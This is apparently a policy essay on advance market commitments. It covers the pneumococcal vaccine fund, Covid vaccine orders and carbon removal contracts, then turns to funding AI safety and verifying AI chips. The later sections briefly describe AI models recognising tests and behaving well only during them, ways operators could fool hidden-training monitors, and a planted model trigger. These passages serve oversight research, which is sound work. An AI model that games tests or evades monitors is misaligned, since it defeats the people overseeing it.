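How donors divide the money can strongly affect how much factory capacity firms build. A fund of $1.5 billion that adds $3.50 to the price of each dose runs out after about 429 million doses. If there is only one maker, a factory making 30 million doses a year would collect the whole fund in about 14 years, and one making 60 million would collect it in about seven. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) shows that if the fund earns interest in the meantime, waiting costs the firm nothing, so the fund gives it no extra reason to build the larger factory. Strong competition would fix this, because a slow firm would lose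 money to a faster one, but only two firms were close to having a suitable pneumococcal vaccine. The better solution in the paper's model is to give each firm a share of the fund that depends on how much it commits to supply. A contract that specifies the size of the factory could do better still.

### The terms of the pneumococcal fund

Italy pledged $635 million, the United Kingdom $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each. The scheme opened in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, bought the vaccines.

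Gavi expected the 73 eligible countries to need 200 million doses a year. To take part, a maker had to commit to supplying a share of that for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. It then received the same share of the $1.5 billion fund as a top-up, which brought the price of its first doses to $7. Countries paid about 20 cents of the cost of each dose.

A maker that pledges 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of 200 million, for example, is entitled to 15 percent of the fund, which is $225 million. At a top-up of $3.50 a dose, that covers about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million the firm will supply over ten years. If it charges the maximum throughout, it earns $1,050 million from the ordinary price and $225 million from the top-up, an average of $4.25 a dose. Pledging one million more doses a year would add $7.5 million to its share, which gives it a reason to build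 a bigger factory that a simple top-up would not.

GSK and Pfizer each signed exactly this contract in March 2010. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* has the terms of every later round as well.

| Year | Maker | Doses promised per year | Share of the fund | Price after the top-up, when signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | GSK and Pfizer | 30 million each | $225 million each | $3.50 |
| 2011 | GSK and Pfizer | 18 million each | $135 million each | $3.50 |
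| 2013 | GSK | 24 million | $180 million | $3.40 |
| 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | $195 million | $3.40, then $3.30 |
| 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $142.5 million | $2.95 |
| 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $75 million | $2.00 |

The makers promised 175 million doses a year in all, and $187.5 million of the fund was still unallocated after the last contract.

The deal bound the vaccine makers more tightly than the donors. Donors paid the top-up only on doses that countries ordered, and the standard contract guaranteed purchases of just 20, 15 and 10 percent in its first three years. In 2013 Pfizer asked for more certainty, and Gavi guaranteed payment for 80 percent of the doses contracted from 2013 to 2015. In exchange, Pfizer cut its price by 10 cents a dose, and then by another 10 cents, on everything it still had to supply.

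### How much faster the vaccine arrived

According to Gavi, the countries it supports started using the new vaccines one year after rich countries did, instead of the usual ten or so. By 2016 the vaccines had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, and annual supply later passed 160 million doses, enough for more than 50 million children. By 2018 nearly half of the children in Gavi countries were getting all three doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. India, the largest eligible country, held that share down by waiting until 2017 to start and then starting in only five states.

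To estimate how much of this the AMC caused, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in children. Gavi bought the rotavirus vaccine over a similar period without an AMC. For each vaccine, they divided coverage in Gavi countries by coverage worldwide and tracked the ratio from the year of first use. Gavi countries caught up with the world almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. If they had caught up as slowly as they did for rotavirus, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised. At three doses per child and 0.063 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) saved per dose, that comes to more than 12 million DALYs, or years of healthy life that would have been lost to illness or early death.

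One comparison vaccine is thin evidence, and pneumococcus kills more children than rotavirus, so health ministries had more reason to hurry. The ratio also rises when countries outside the programme are slow to adopt, which has nothing to do with Gavi. In 2015, an outside evaluation for Gavi found that coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine was three to four times that of two other new vaccines at the same stage. But the evaluators wouldn't credit the AMC alone, because other Gavi programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization (WHO) had also helped. The final evaluation, which drew on interviews with 71 experts, similarly concluded that the AMC had sped up adoption, though demand might well have been high without it.

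Kremer and colleagues reply that the AMC was worth having even if there was only a small chance that it sped things up. By their figures, donors allocated about $1.3 billion in top-ups, so if the AMC caused the whole gap of 12 million DALYs, each DALY saved cost roughly $109 in subsidy. The WHO calls a health programme highly cost-effective if it saves a DALY for less than the average income per person, which was $1,638 a year in Gavi countries in 2009. By that standard, the subsidy was worthwhile if there was a 7 percent chance that it caused the gap. But the standard is lenient, and a donor who could save a DALY for $150 some other way would need to be at least 70 percent sure of this.

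The number of lives saved is also uncertain. The donors hoped to prevent seven million deaths by 2030, and the 2015 evaluation put the likely figure at over three million. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine had saved 700,000 lives by about 2019, after more than 150 million children had received it. Chen et al. (2024), using a newer model, estimate that one of the two main vaccines could prevent 697,000 deaths in 112 countries (range 359,000 to 1,040,000). That total is nearly the same, but it covers all children born between 2000 and 2030. This includes several times as many vaccinated children, so the benefit for each child would be much smaller than Kremer and colleagues assumed.

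### Objections to the vaccine scheme

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) has been one of the scheme's sharpest critics. In its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), MSF first criticizes the choice of disease. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000, but poor countries lacked it because of its price. Two vaccines suited to poor countries were already in late trials when the donors chose pneumococcal disease as the target.

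MSF is right about research. Both evaluations found no sign that the AMC sped up the development of new vaccines, and Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, reach the same conclusion. The only innovation the evaluators credit to the AMC is in packaging, where makers put several doses in one vial and so cut the cost of each. But MSF's objection doesn't weaken the claim about factories. In the entry model, sales in rich countries gave GSK and Pfizer a large private value, b, for finishing the research. Building a factory big enough to serve 73 poor countries was a separate decision with a much smaller b, and there a reward could change what the firms did. The 2015 evaluation found that both firms expanded their capacity in response to the AMC and its contracts.

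MSF also objects that GSK and Pfizer got 82 percent of the fund. No other company had a pneumococcal vaccine with WHO approval until 2019, according to *Development strategy and lessons learned for a 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine (PNEUMOSIL®)*, an article on the Serum Institute's vaccine. UNICEF left part of the fund unspent in each round to give other companies a reason to enter. The Serum Institute did not qualify until ten years after the scheme opened, and it had a lot of push funding for its research. It received $75 million, a share that its executive director complained amounted to "a few crumbs".

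The price is the hardest part to judge. MSF argues that the donors set the $3.50 ceiling without knowing what the vaccine cost to make, and could have set it lower. Kremer and colleagues answer that production cost is the wrong figure to use, because a firm also has to recover the cost of its factory and may fear that richer countries will demand the same low price. Donors therefore need to know the lowest price the firm would accept, which the firm has no reason to reveal.

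They work out how much risk a donor should take to get a lower price. Cutting the price from $3.50 to $2 saves $1.50 a dose. If the donor's next-best health programme saves a DALY for $1,638, that $1.50 buys about 0.0009 DALYs, whereas a dose of the vaccine saves 0.063. The lower price is then a mistake if it adds even a 1.5 percent risk that the makers will refuse. But if the next-best programme saves a DALY for $150, the donor can accept a risk of 25 percent. The case for paying a higher price therefore depends on how much health the donor could buy elsewhere. The vaccine took up about 43 percent of Gavi's vaccine spending from 2016 to 2020. On the 1.65 billion doses that GSK and Pfizer contracted to supply, every 50 cents off the price would have saved $825 million.

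Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the two firms would probably have joined at a lower price, since both carried on after prices fell. They also note that the price was low compared with the $12 or more a dose that lower-income countries in the Americas were paying.

MSF reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. It blames forecasts that were too low, because manufacturers built only the capacity their contracts required. But the final evaluation found that Gavi's forecasts were too optimistic and that manufacturers had lost confidence in Gavi as a result. Both can be true at different times. In 2013 the contracts called for 146 million doses in 2016, but Gavi's later records show 134 million for that year.

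### Targets close to market and far from it

Kremer and colleagues call the pneumococcal vaccine a technologically close target because firms had already done most of the research. The inventors of the advance market commitment had designed it for distant targets, such as a malaria vaccine, for which firms still have to do the research. Kremer and colleagues argue that close and distant targets call for quite different purchase promises.

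When a product is close to ready, the donor's money has to pay for factory capacity. The donor can learn from published trials whether the product works, and experts can describe it precisely. But the donor doesn't know the firm's costs, which the firm learns as it settles its production process.

For a distant target, the reward must also pay for research that will probably fail. In the entry model, a firm with costs of 20, other work worth 15 and a private value of 20 needs a reward of about 19 if its chance of success is 90 percent, but 330 if its chance is 10 percent. The donor pays nothing if every firm fails, but has to be able to promise the larger sum. Bargaining is easier in one way, because early on the firm doesn't know its production costs either and so has less hidden information to use.

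Nobody can fully specify a distant product in advance, so it matters more that countries pay part of the price themselves. Kremer and colleagues give the example of a malaria vaccine that meets every item in the specification but is useless because scientists have already wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. Countries that have to pay even a little for each dose won't order it, and the donors keep their money. Testing demand this way mattered less for the pneumococcal vaccine, and Kremer and colleagues think a lower contribution might have led India to join sooner.

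The number of winners also matters more when the target is distant, because attracting any firm may take the whole reward. Saving part of the fund for later entrants, as UNICEF did, reduces what the first firm can expect to earn. The original plan was to concentrate the money on one supplier and rely on the price cap to protect buyers afterwards.

Politicians tend to prefer close targets, because a distant one may not produce results until they have left office. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several promises at once, some likely to succeed quickly. *Market-driven, value-based, advance commitment (MVAC)* proposes an advance commitment for a distant target, a new tuberculosis treatment whose candidate drugs are still at an early stage. The buyers would be middle-income countries including Brazil, India and China. Each would pay a price based on the treatment's value and what the country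 could afford, and less for a drug that met only part of the specification.

### Covid-19: money for research or orders for doses

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to speed up the development and delivery of Covid-19 vaccines. WGCU (2021), a Florida public broadcaster, reported that officials started with about 100 candidates and cut the list to 14, then to eight. They paid some companies to develop a vaccine and only ordered doses from others. The table uses the grouping of the Congressional Research Service (2020), which does research for the US Congress.

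| Company | Federal support | US authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna | Development | December 2020 |
| Janssen | Development | February 2021 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Development | None |
| Merck and IAVI | Development | None; Merck gave up in January 2021 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | Orders for doses only | December 2020 |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford University | Orders for doses only | None |
| Novavax | Orders for doses only | July 2022 |

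By spring 2021, the US had authorised two of the four vaccines that received development money and one of the three that did not. Seven vaccines are too few to show which kind of support works better, and the companies also chose which kind to take. Moncef Slaoui, who led the scientific side of the operation, said that Pfizer wanted no money upfront, only an assurance that there would be a market. Pfizer could pay for its own trials. Moderna, which had never sold a product, took $483 million in April 2020 and another $472 million later. The Sayed and Snyder model of push and pull leaves out firms that are short of cash, but a shortage of cash may have been the most important factor here.

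"Orders for doses" covered contracts with very different terms. Pfizer's was a real purchase promise, worth about $2 billion for 100 million doses, or $20 each, and the government owed nothing until regulators authorised the vaccine. But Nagar and colleagues write that the orders gave companies some financial certainty even if their vaccines failed, and an order that pays out regardless is push funding. A later version of the Congressional Research Service note puts Janssen in both groups, so the division was not clear-cut. *The Funding*, by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that the government had obligated about $13 billion to six companies by the end of 2020. The government's orders eventually came to $29.2 billion, nearly 20 times the pneumococcal fund.

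Pfizer's contract is the purest case of pull funding, and it probably added the least to research. Pfizer and BioNTech had started work together in March 2020, four months before signing it, and demand for a vaccine was worldwide. BioNTech also had money from the German government. Nagar and colleagues likewise argue that demand was already so high that Warp Speed's orders can't have added much to it, and that the vaccines relied on decades of publicly funded research.

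The orders probably did more for manufacturing. Companies made doses while trials were still running, and a firm without a buyer would be slow to spend money on doses it might have to throw away. As with the pneumococcal vaccine, the clearest effect was on how much firms made and how soon, although here the government took on much of the risk.

### Frontier's carbon removal contracts

Frontier is a rare example of an advance market commitment (AMC) aimed at technology that barely existed, though its buyers are companies rather than governments. Stripe, a payments company, launched it in 2022 with partners including Google's parent, Alphabet, and they pledged $925 million to buy permanent carbon removal by 2030. At the time, about a dozen companies were trying to remove carbon permanently. Their methods range from spreading crushed rock on fields to pulling carbon dioxide from the air with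 machines.

Most of the money goes into offtakes, which are binding contracts to buy future tonnes at an agreed price, and Frontier pays only on delivery. A smaller part goes into prepurchases, which pay young companies early, and research grants, so Frontier also mixes pull and push. NULIFE, a Canadian company that turns biological waste into oil and stores it in salt caverns, sold Frontier's buyers a small prepurchase in 2024. In December 2025, after it had delivered more than half of those tonnes, the buyers signed a $44.2 million offtake for 122,000 tonnes between 2026 and 2030, or about $362 a tonne (Frontier (2025)).

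By October 2026 Frontier's buyers had contracted to buy 1,835,427 tonnes of carbon removal for $679 million, an average of $370 a tonne. Companies had delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5 percent, according to Frontier's *Progress* (2026).

That share looks worse than it is, because most of the contracts run for years. The pneumococcal scheme also started slowly. By the end of 2013, four years after it opened, about 170 million of the 1.46 billion doses under contract had been supplied, or 12 percent, according to Gavi's records. Frontier needs much faster growth, however. Companies delivered about 64,000 tonnes between November 2025 and October 2026. If deliveries doubled every year from there, they would not reach the total already contracted until late 2030.

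Deliveries in 2025 were 2.3 times those of 2024, but still only about 23,000 tonnes. In a letter to its buyers, Frontier (2026) admits that many companies delivered late or less than they had promised. Some had trouble keeping equipment running as they scaled up, and others were waiting for underground storage or for someone to verify their results. But in 2024 and 2025, companies in the portfolio started building plants that could together remove two million tonnes a year, more than Frontier has ordered in total. If the plants work, the companies could easily fulfil Frontier's contracts.

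Late delivery costs the buyers little under an offtake agreement. At the average price, the tonnes delivered so far are worth about $34 million, so the buyers still hold most of the $679 million, apart from what they prepaid. The companies bear the cost because they have to borrow to build a plant long before they earn anything from it.

It is harder to say how much Frontier caused. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) reports that hundreds of companies now work on carbon removal, and that more than 350 other corporate buyers have bought almost four million tonnes since 2022. But Microsoft, which is outside the fund, bought about 90 percent of all carbon removal credits sold in 2025, according to *Reflecting on Progress*, a review of the year's sales. Many companies might have started up to sell to Microsoft alone. The best evidence that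 Frontier made a difference comes from methods that had no customers. Frontier was the first offtake buyer for five of the seven companies it signed offtakes with in 2025, and its buyers signed the first commercial deals for several methods. Under the entry model, a reward should matter for such methods because b was close to zero.

### What the promise depends on

#### A buyer that firms believe

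A promise can't solve the hold-up problem if the buyer can back out. Kremer and colleagues show that if donors can spend the fund on something else, a basic AMC gives firms no reason to invest. The pneumococcal donors dealt with this by paying their money to the World Bank, which held it for the scheme. Pfizer was willing to cut its price for a firmer guarantee, which suggests that companies still had doubts, though more about orders than about the fund.

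Carbon removal companies can trust Frontier's contracts, but they also need to know who will buy after Frontier. Frontier estimates that removing a billion tonnes a year would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which in practice governments would have to pay. In June 2026 Frontier's buyers, who now include Google and Anthropic, added $915 million, bringing the total to $1.8 billion. With the new money, Frontier will sign contracts only with companies that can point to laws likely to fund their removals after the contract ends. Pneumococcal vaccine makers had an easier time because Gavi was going to keep buying vaccines anyway.

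#### A product that someone can test

The AMC did not have to design its own test of whether vaccines were safe and effective, because regulators and the WHO already judged that. An independent committee checked that each vaccine met the scheme's specification. Pfizer's Covid contract could also depend on a regulator's decision, because that review already existed.

No such test existed for permanent carbon removal in 2022. Frontier says there were no outside registries or agreed methods for measuring it. A company that injects carbon dioxide underground can weigh it, but one that spreads crushed rock over farmland has to estimate the result from soil samples and, at larger scale, from models, because the rock absorbs carbon slowly across a wide area. Registries can now verify all the main removal methods, but waiting for them was one reason deliveries were late in 2025.

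A carbon removal buyer also must rely on measurement to know whether the product is good. A company that buys a tonne of removal sees only a certificate, which is all it needs for its climate targets. A vaccine AMC has a built-in market test, because clinics will stop ordering a vaccine that doesn't work or that parents refuse.

#### A price set before anyone knows the cost

The three programmes set prices differently. The pneumococcal donors set one price ceiling for all manufacturers, and over ten years bargaining and a new entrant brought it down to $2.90 and then $2. The US government agreed a separate price for each Covid order and accepted that some would be high, because delay cost more. Frontier negotiates with each company separately and pays an average of $370 a tonne. It thinks the main methods could eventually cost between $60 and $300, and it pays more now to find out which of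 them can get cheaper.

MSF wants makers to disclose their costs before donors set a price. That could work for a close target, where the maker knows its costs and a donor could audit them. It would be little use for a plant that no one has built yet, but a donor can sign small contracts first and base the price of later ones on what the first ones cost, as Frontier did with NULIFE. This partly brings back the hold-up problem, because a firm that shows it can produce cheaply should expect a lower offer next time.

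## Using lists, prizes and purchase promises for AI verification and safety

Governments pay for AI safety research mostly through grants, and the sums are small. Britain's Alignment Project gave out £27 million in its first round, about a fiftieth of what companies have pledged to spend on carbon removal through Frontier. A government that wanted to move more compute and researchers towards safety could pay for listed safety tasks, give compute as the reward, promise to buy hardware that inspectors can check, or attach conditions to compute it already subsidises. Britain has tried a version of nearly all of these, but ministers have published no safety or verification requirement for the AI chips they have promised to buy.

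### Paying for safety research

Alignment research looks for ways to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards in February 2026. The project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average award of about £450,000. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the money.

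The Alignment Project pays teams the way a grant does. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, teams receive money monthly in arrears when they submit milestone reports, whether or not their idea works. The UK government also offered up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. Split equally among 60 projects, that would be at most about £83,000 each, enough for experiments on small models but far too little to train a large one.

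Some awards seem more likely than others to have funded work that would not have happened otherwise. LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded, won a grant for "Scientist AI", a system it was already developing. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won one to apply the economics of rules and incentives to AI control. In their case, the money more plausibly drew them and their colleagues into a new field. The 41 shortlisted teams that lost would make a good comparison group, like the near-winners in the Air Force study, but 101 teams in total are too few to detect a modest effect. No results have appeared yet.

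In February UK AISI said applications for a second round would open in the summer. It now says on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants. A researcher who changed fields in the hope of a second round would have reason to be more cautious next time.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research much as DARPA does, has a larger programme, the £59 million *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's founders planned to build mathematical tools for checking AI-made designs, then specialised AI systems that would use the tools, and then demonstrations in physical systems such as energy grids. The second stage had a budget of £18 million for a single team, according to DevelopmentAid's grant listing *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

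ARIA gave up that stage in late 2025 and later cancelled the second phase of the physical demonstrations. The founders had thought that companies might not release AI with dangerous uses to the public, which would leave room for a safer, specialised alternative. But companies did release such models, and general models improved so quickly that ARIA saw little point in building its own. It now puts more into the tools and applies them to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals in May, sought teams to build and verify security-critical software and hardware, and others to attack the results.

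A prize would have been much harder to redirect. If ARIA had promised in 2024 to pay for the original demonstrations, it would have had to either pay for something it no longer wanted or break its promise. The change of plan also has a drawback, because ARIA moved into a field where companies were already spending heavily. Five months after the call, Anthropic and Theorem published their proofs for 123 software libraries.

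The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a research programme on understanding, controlling and protecting AI systems. DARPA would lead it, with help from the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. The plan came a week before Britain's announcement, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. It gave no budget and no target that a tester could check, whereas China's November 2025 list sets numerical targets for its safety tasks.

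### Giving compute, with or without conditions

Compute is an attractive reward for academics, who often can't afford enough of it. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US programme that lends researchers computing power, data and models. According to the National Science Foundation (NSF), it has supported over 800 projects since 2024 with the help of more than 25 private partners. In September 2026 the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the programme (Bruch 2026). The NSF announced no safety target for NAIRR, so how much it helps safety depends on what researchers propose.

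Chinese cities give companies vouchers that cover part of the bill for renting chips. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in July 2025. Vouchers reduce the cost of all AI work, so they don't steer companies towards safety unless the city limits what the vouchers can be spent on.

Britain comes closer to attaching conditions. Sovereign AI, a government fund for AI companies, offers start-ups up to a million hours of chip time on public supercomputers after due diligence, and one of its focus areas is "trust & assurance". A million chip-hours is 114 chips running for a year. Meta used about 20 times as much during the 54 days of Llama 3 training described earlier. The offer of chip time could decide what a start-up works on, but a company training the largest models doesn't need it and could decline the conditions.

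Public supercomputers could be more useful as test sites. The government owns them, so it could install monitoring equipment without asking a cloud company's permission. It could then have one team run hidden training jobs while another tries to detect them. Requiring users to accept the monitoring would be a small burden on them.

### Britain's purchase promise for AI chips

In December 2026 the UK government used an advance market commitment (AMC) to buy AI hardware. Its *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, that make hardware for inference (running a trained model to answer users). The machines will go into the AI Research Resource, Britain's public supercomputing network, where researchers and the AI Security Institute (AISI) can use them.

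UK ministers first promised £100 million to buy technology and boost the AI sector. The news report *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* compared the scheme to the state's purchases of Covid-19 vaccines. In June, the government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the sum to £150 million, with a further £250 million for specialised chips to follow. The stated aims are jobs, exports and a stronger domestic industry.

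As with the pneumococcal vaccine, the products were already close to market. Fractile raised £165 million from investors in May 2026, and OLIX raised a nine-figure sum in August, so both would probably have continued without the contracts. The government may have brought forward each company's first large installation, which is useful to a company with no customers.

According to the plan, the state can set expectations for performance and security in what it buys, and the plan puts £18 million into separate research on hardware security. But its description of the AMC does not require chips to prove where they are or what they have run. The state could add that requirement to the coming £250 million purchase. New chip companies are also easier to persuade than established ones, because they have fewer customers to upset and their designs are less settled.

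### What inspectors would need to know

To check compliance with a rule on AI training, an inspector has to know where the chips are, what they have been running and whether the evidence is genuine. Scientific advisers in the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) think inspectors can check the amount, use and location of computing power now or will be able to soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology.

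#### Location

A chip's location is the easiest thing to check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a method in which a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply with a round trip of 5 milliseconds comes from no more than 500 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply, but can make it arrive sooner only by extracting the key and putting it in a machine closer to the server.

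That precision is enough only for some borders. A 500 km circle around Singapore is far from China, but one around Hanoi includes part of it. Each millisecond the chip spends computing its signature adds about 100 km of uncertainty. The method also can't locate chips in a warehouse or in transit, because they are switched off.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that governments could set this up in about a year. Ansari (2026) estimates in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that it would cost less than $1 million. Physical visits remain useful but are easier to fake than one might expect. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

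#### Use

Training and inference draw power differently, so an inspector can learn something about a chip's work from outside it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a sensor around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. He fitted a statistical model to the permitted work only, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. When he alternated hidden training with permitted inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds.

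The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 sensors would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. An inspector could probably ignore most of them, because a real training run would set off many neighbouring sensors at once. A more serious weakness is that the operator could secretly train a model while the inspector records the permitted work. The monitor would then treat training as normal and might not raise an alarm.

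Another approach, proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), is to keep a tamper-resistant record of all traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world. Inspectors could later compare this record with what the operator declared. The two sides don't need to trust the same chip, so the approach could suit rival states.

#### Amount

Measuring how much compute a training run consumed is much harder if the operator may be lying. Ansari describes three designs for a meter inside the chip:

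- Engineers could spread up to 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks with use. At under 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100.
- They could put a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip, to watch everything that goes in and out. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.
- They could reuse the performance counters that the H100 already has. This is the cheapest design and the weakest, because Nvidia built the counters for finding faults and an operator can reach them through the chip's own software.

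None of these has a working prototype that is secure enough for inspections. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide adoption another four years. If work began in early 2027, the technology would therefore be in wide use between 2032 and 2035.

A developer could also prove its total after the fact by saving copies of the model during training, along with the data used between them. An inspector would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches and check that the results match. This method, called proof of training, covers only runs the developer admits to. Ansari rates it and on-chip meters among the least mature of 20 mechanisms.

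#### Honest evidence

No chip can withstand a well-equipped state that has a year to attack it in a laboratory. Ansari argues that inspectors only need to be able to see afterwards that someone has opened it, which is the approach the International Atomic Energy Agency takes with seals on nuclear equipment. Cheating on a useful scale requires opening many chips, so a modest inspection is likely to catch it. If an operator opens 1,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000, an inspector who examines 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one opened chip.

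None of this helps with a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* doesn't cover undeclared compute. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checks between rival states, raised this gap as an objection. The draft's author agreed that it was important and thought the solution was mostly political. Satellites, electricity records and intelligence agencies are better suited than a prize to finding undeclared data centres.

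### What could pass an acceptance test

Organisers could test several of these mechanisms as DARPA tested entries in the AI Cyber Challenge, against answers that only the organisers knew.

| Target | How a tester could check it | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Move chips to secret sites, try to fake their replies and compare the reported positions | Chips that are switched off or unregistered |
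| Detection of hidden training | Run training at random times and count detections and false alarms | Clusters without sensors, and new disguises |
| Tamper-evident case | Pay attackers to open some cases, then ask inspectors to pick them out | Methods that no attacker tried |
| On-chip meter | Run jobs of known size and compare the readings | Attacks by a state with a chip laboratory |
| Monitor for a misbehaving AI | Have a strong model attempt harmful actions and count how many a weaker one catches | Misbehaviour unlike the examples |
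| Aligned model | No agreed test | Not applicable |

The target for the monitor comes from *AI safety prizes*, a July 2026 article by Oscar Delaney on which safety problems suit prizes. The monitor would have to catch a minimum share of harmful actions within a limited compute budget. The sponsor should also cap false alarms, or a monitor that flags everything would win. For research into how AI systems work inside, Delaney's template is the $50,000 prize that the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered for finding a hidden trigger that Jane Street had planted in a public model.

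Delaney doubts that anyone can write a technical specification for alignment. A test shows how a model behaves in situations the tester thought of, but people who worry about alignment mainly worry about the ones the tester missed. A capable model might also recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. Adding questions doesn't solve this, because the model could recognise those too. Schmidt Sciences, a charity that funds alignment research, says the field has no scientific understanding of what makes an AI system trustworthy. A sponsor needs some such understanding to write a fair specification.

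A sponsor could use judges instead. Delaney mentions a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, payable when a varied panel of safety researchers agrees with high certainty that someone has done it. He sensibly prefers to reward smaller steps. If the panelists disagree about whether alignment is a single problem, they may never agree to pay, and a company that expects this won't spend money trying to win.

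### Proposals for safety prizes and their critics

Delaney thinks verification hardware is the best candidate for pull funding because sponsors can describe what they want in detail. He proposes an advance market commitment for devices that would limit data centres to inference, an idea he credits to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

One way to build such a device is to limit the speed of the links between groups of chips. During training, the groups must constantly exchange updates to the model. A full update for a model with a trillion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, is 2 terabytes, which takes 40 seconds to send at 400 gigabits a second but over four hours at 1 gigabit a second. Answering users needs far less traffic between groups, since a link at 1 gigabit a second can carry tens of millions of words each second. But developers are getting better at training with compressed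 or infrequent updates, so a limit that works now may be too loose in a few years, and a specification would have to let the sponsor tighten it.

*Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay entered in a contest about how to spend the OpenAI Foundation's money, argues for billions of dollars in prizes. Investors would back promising teams in return for a share of the winnings, and experts would decide what each outcome was worth. One suggested target is a cheap security measure that independent forecasters judge to lower the risk of someone stealing a model's parameters.

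The essay gives an example of bad judging. XPRIZE, which runs large prize contests, changed the rules of one contest partway through, and many entrants left. Several teams then met the objective criteria but failed a subjective review, so XPRIZE awarded no grand prize. The essay recommends spending a few million dollars on choosing and specifying targets before offering any prize.

#### Gaming

In *donychristie's shortform*, an Effective Altruism Forum user proposes reserving 5 to 10 percent of every pull fund for people who show how to cheat the fund's measure of success. For security hardware, this would be close to an ordinary bug bounty and easy to arrange. Such a reserve could have exposed the loophole in China's target for detecting poisoned data.

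#### Secrecy

Delaney warns that prizes discourage teams from sharing early results, so several teams may repeat the same failed experiments. DARPA countered this by making its contestants' papers or code public. Publishing a security design also lets more people look for weaknesses in it, though it helps attackers too.

An outside auditor may want to keep its test questions private, while the AI developer doesn't want to hand over its model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes running the test in a secure enclave, a part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't look into. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave, and each side releases its data only if the fingerprint matches the software it agreed to. Both sides still have to trust the company that made the chip.

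#### Whether AI will do the work anyway

A commenter on the prize essay objected that companies may already be able to use AI systems to work on safety problems that have a clear score. The private search for software flaws in 2026 supports this. In the entry model, AI labour lowers the cost c, so a smaller prize is enough, but AI labour also makes additionality harder to show. The essayist replied that prizes suit goals that are easy to recognise and hard to reach. Hardware may be a better example than software, because people still have to manufacture it, install it and let attackers try to break it.

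#### Whether the sponsor will pay

In 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that would change its views about the future of AI. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the fund was very unlikely to pay. A sponsor can avoid this risk by giving the money to a trustee in advance, as the pneumococcal vaccine donors did.

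Delaney also argues that a funder whose investments are growing quickly should pay later, since its money might double in the meantime. One of his readers pointed out that if the teams could also double their money, a prize of £2 million next year is worth no more to them than £1 million now. Paying later helps only if the funder expects better returns than the teams do, which is less likely while skilled AI engineers have excellent alternatives.

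### Who would want verifiable chips

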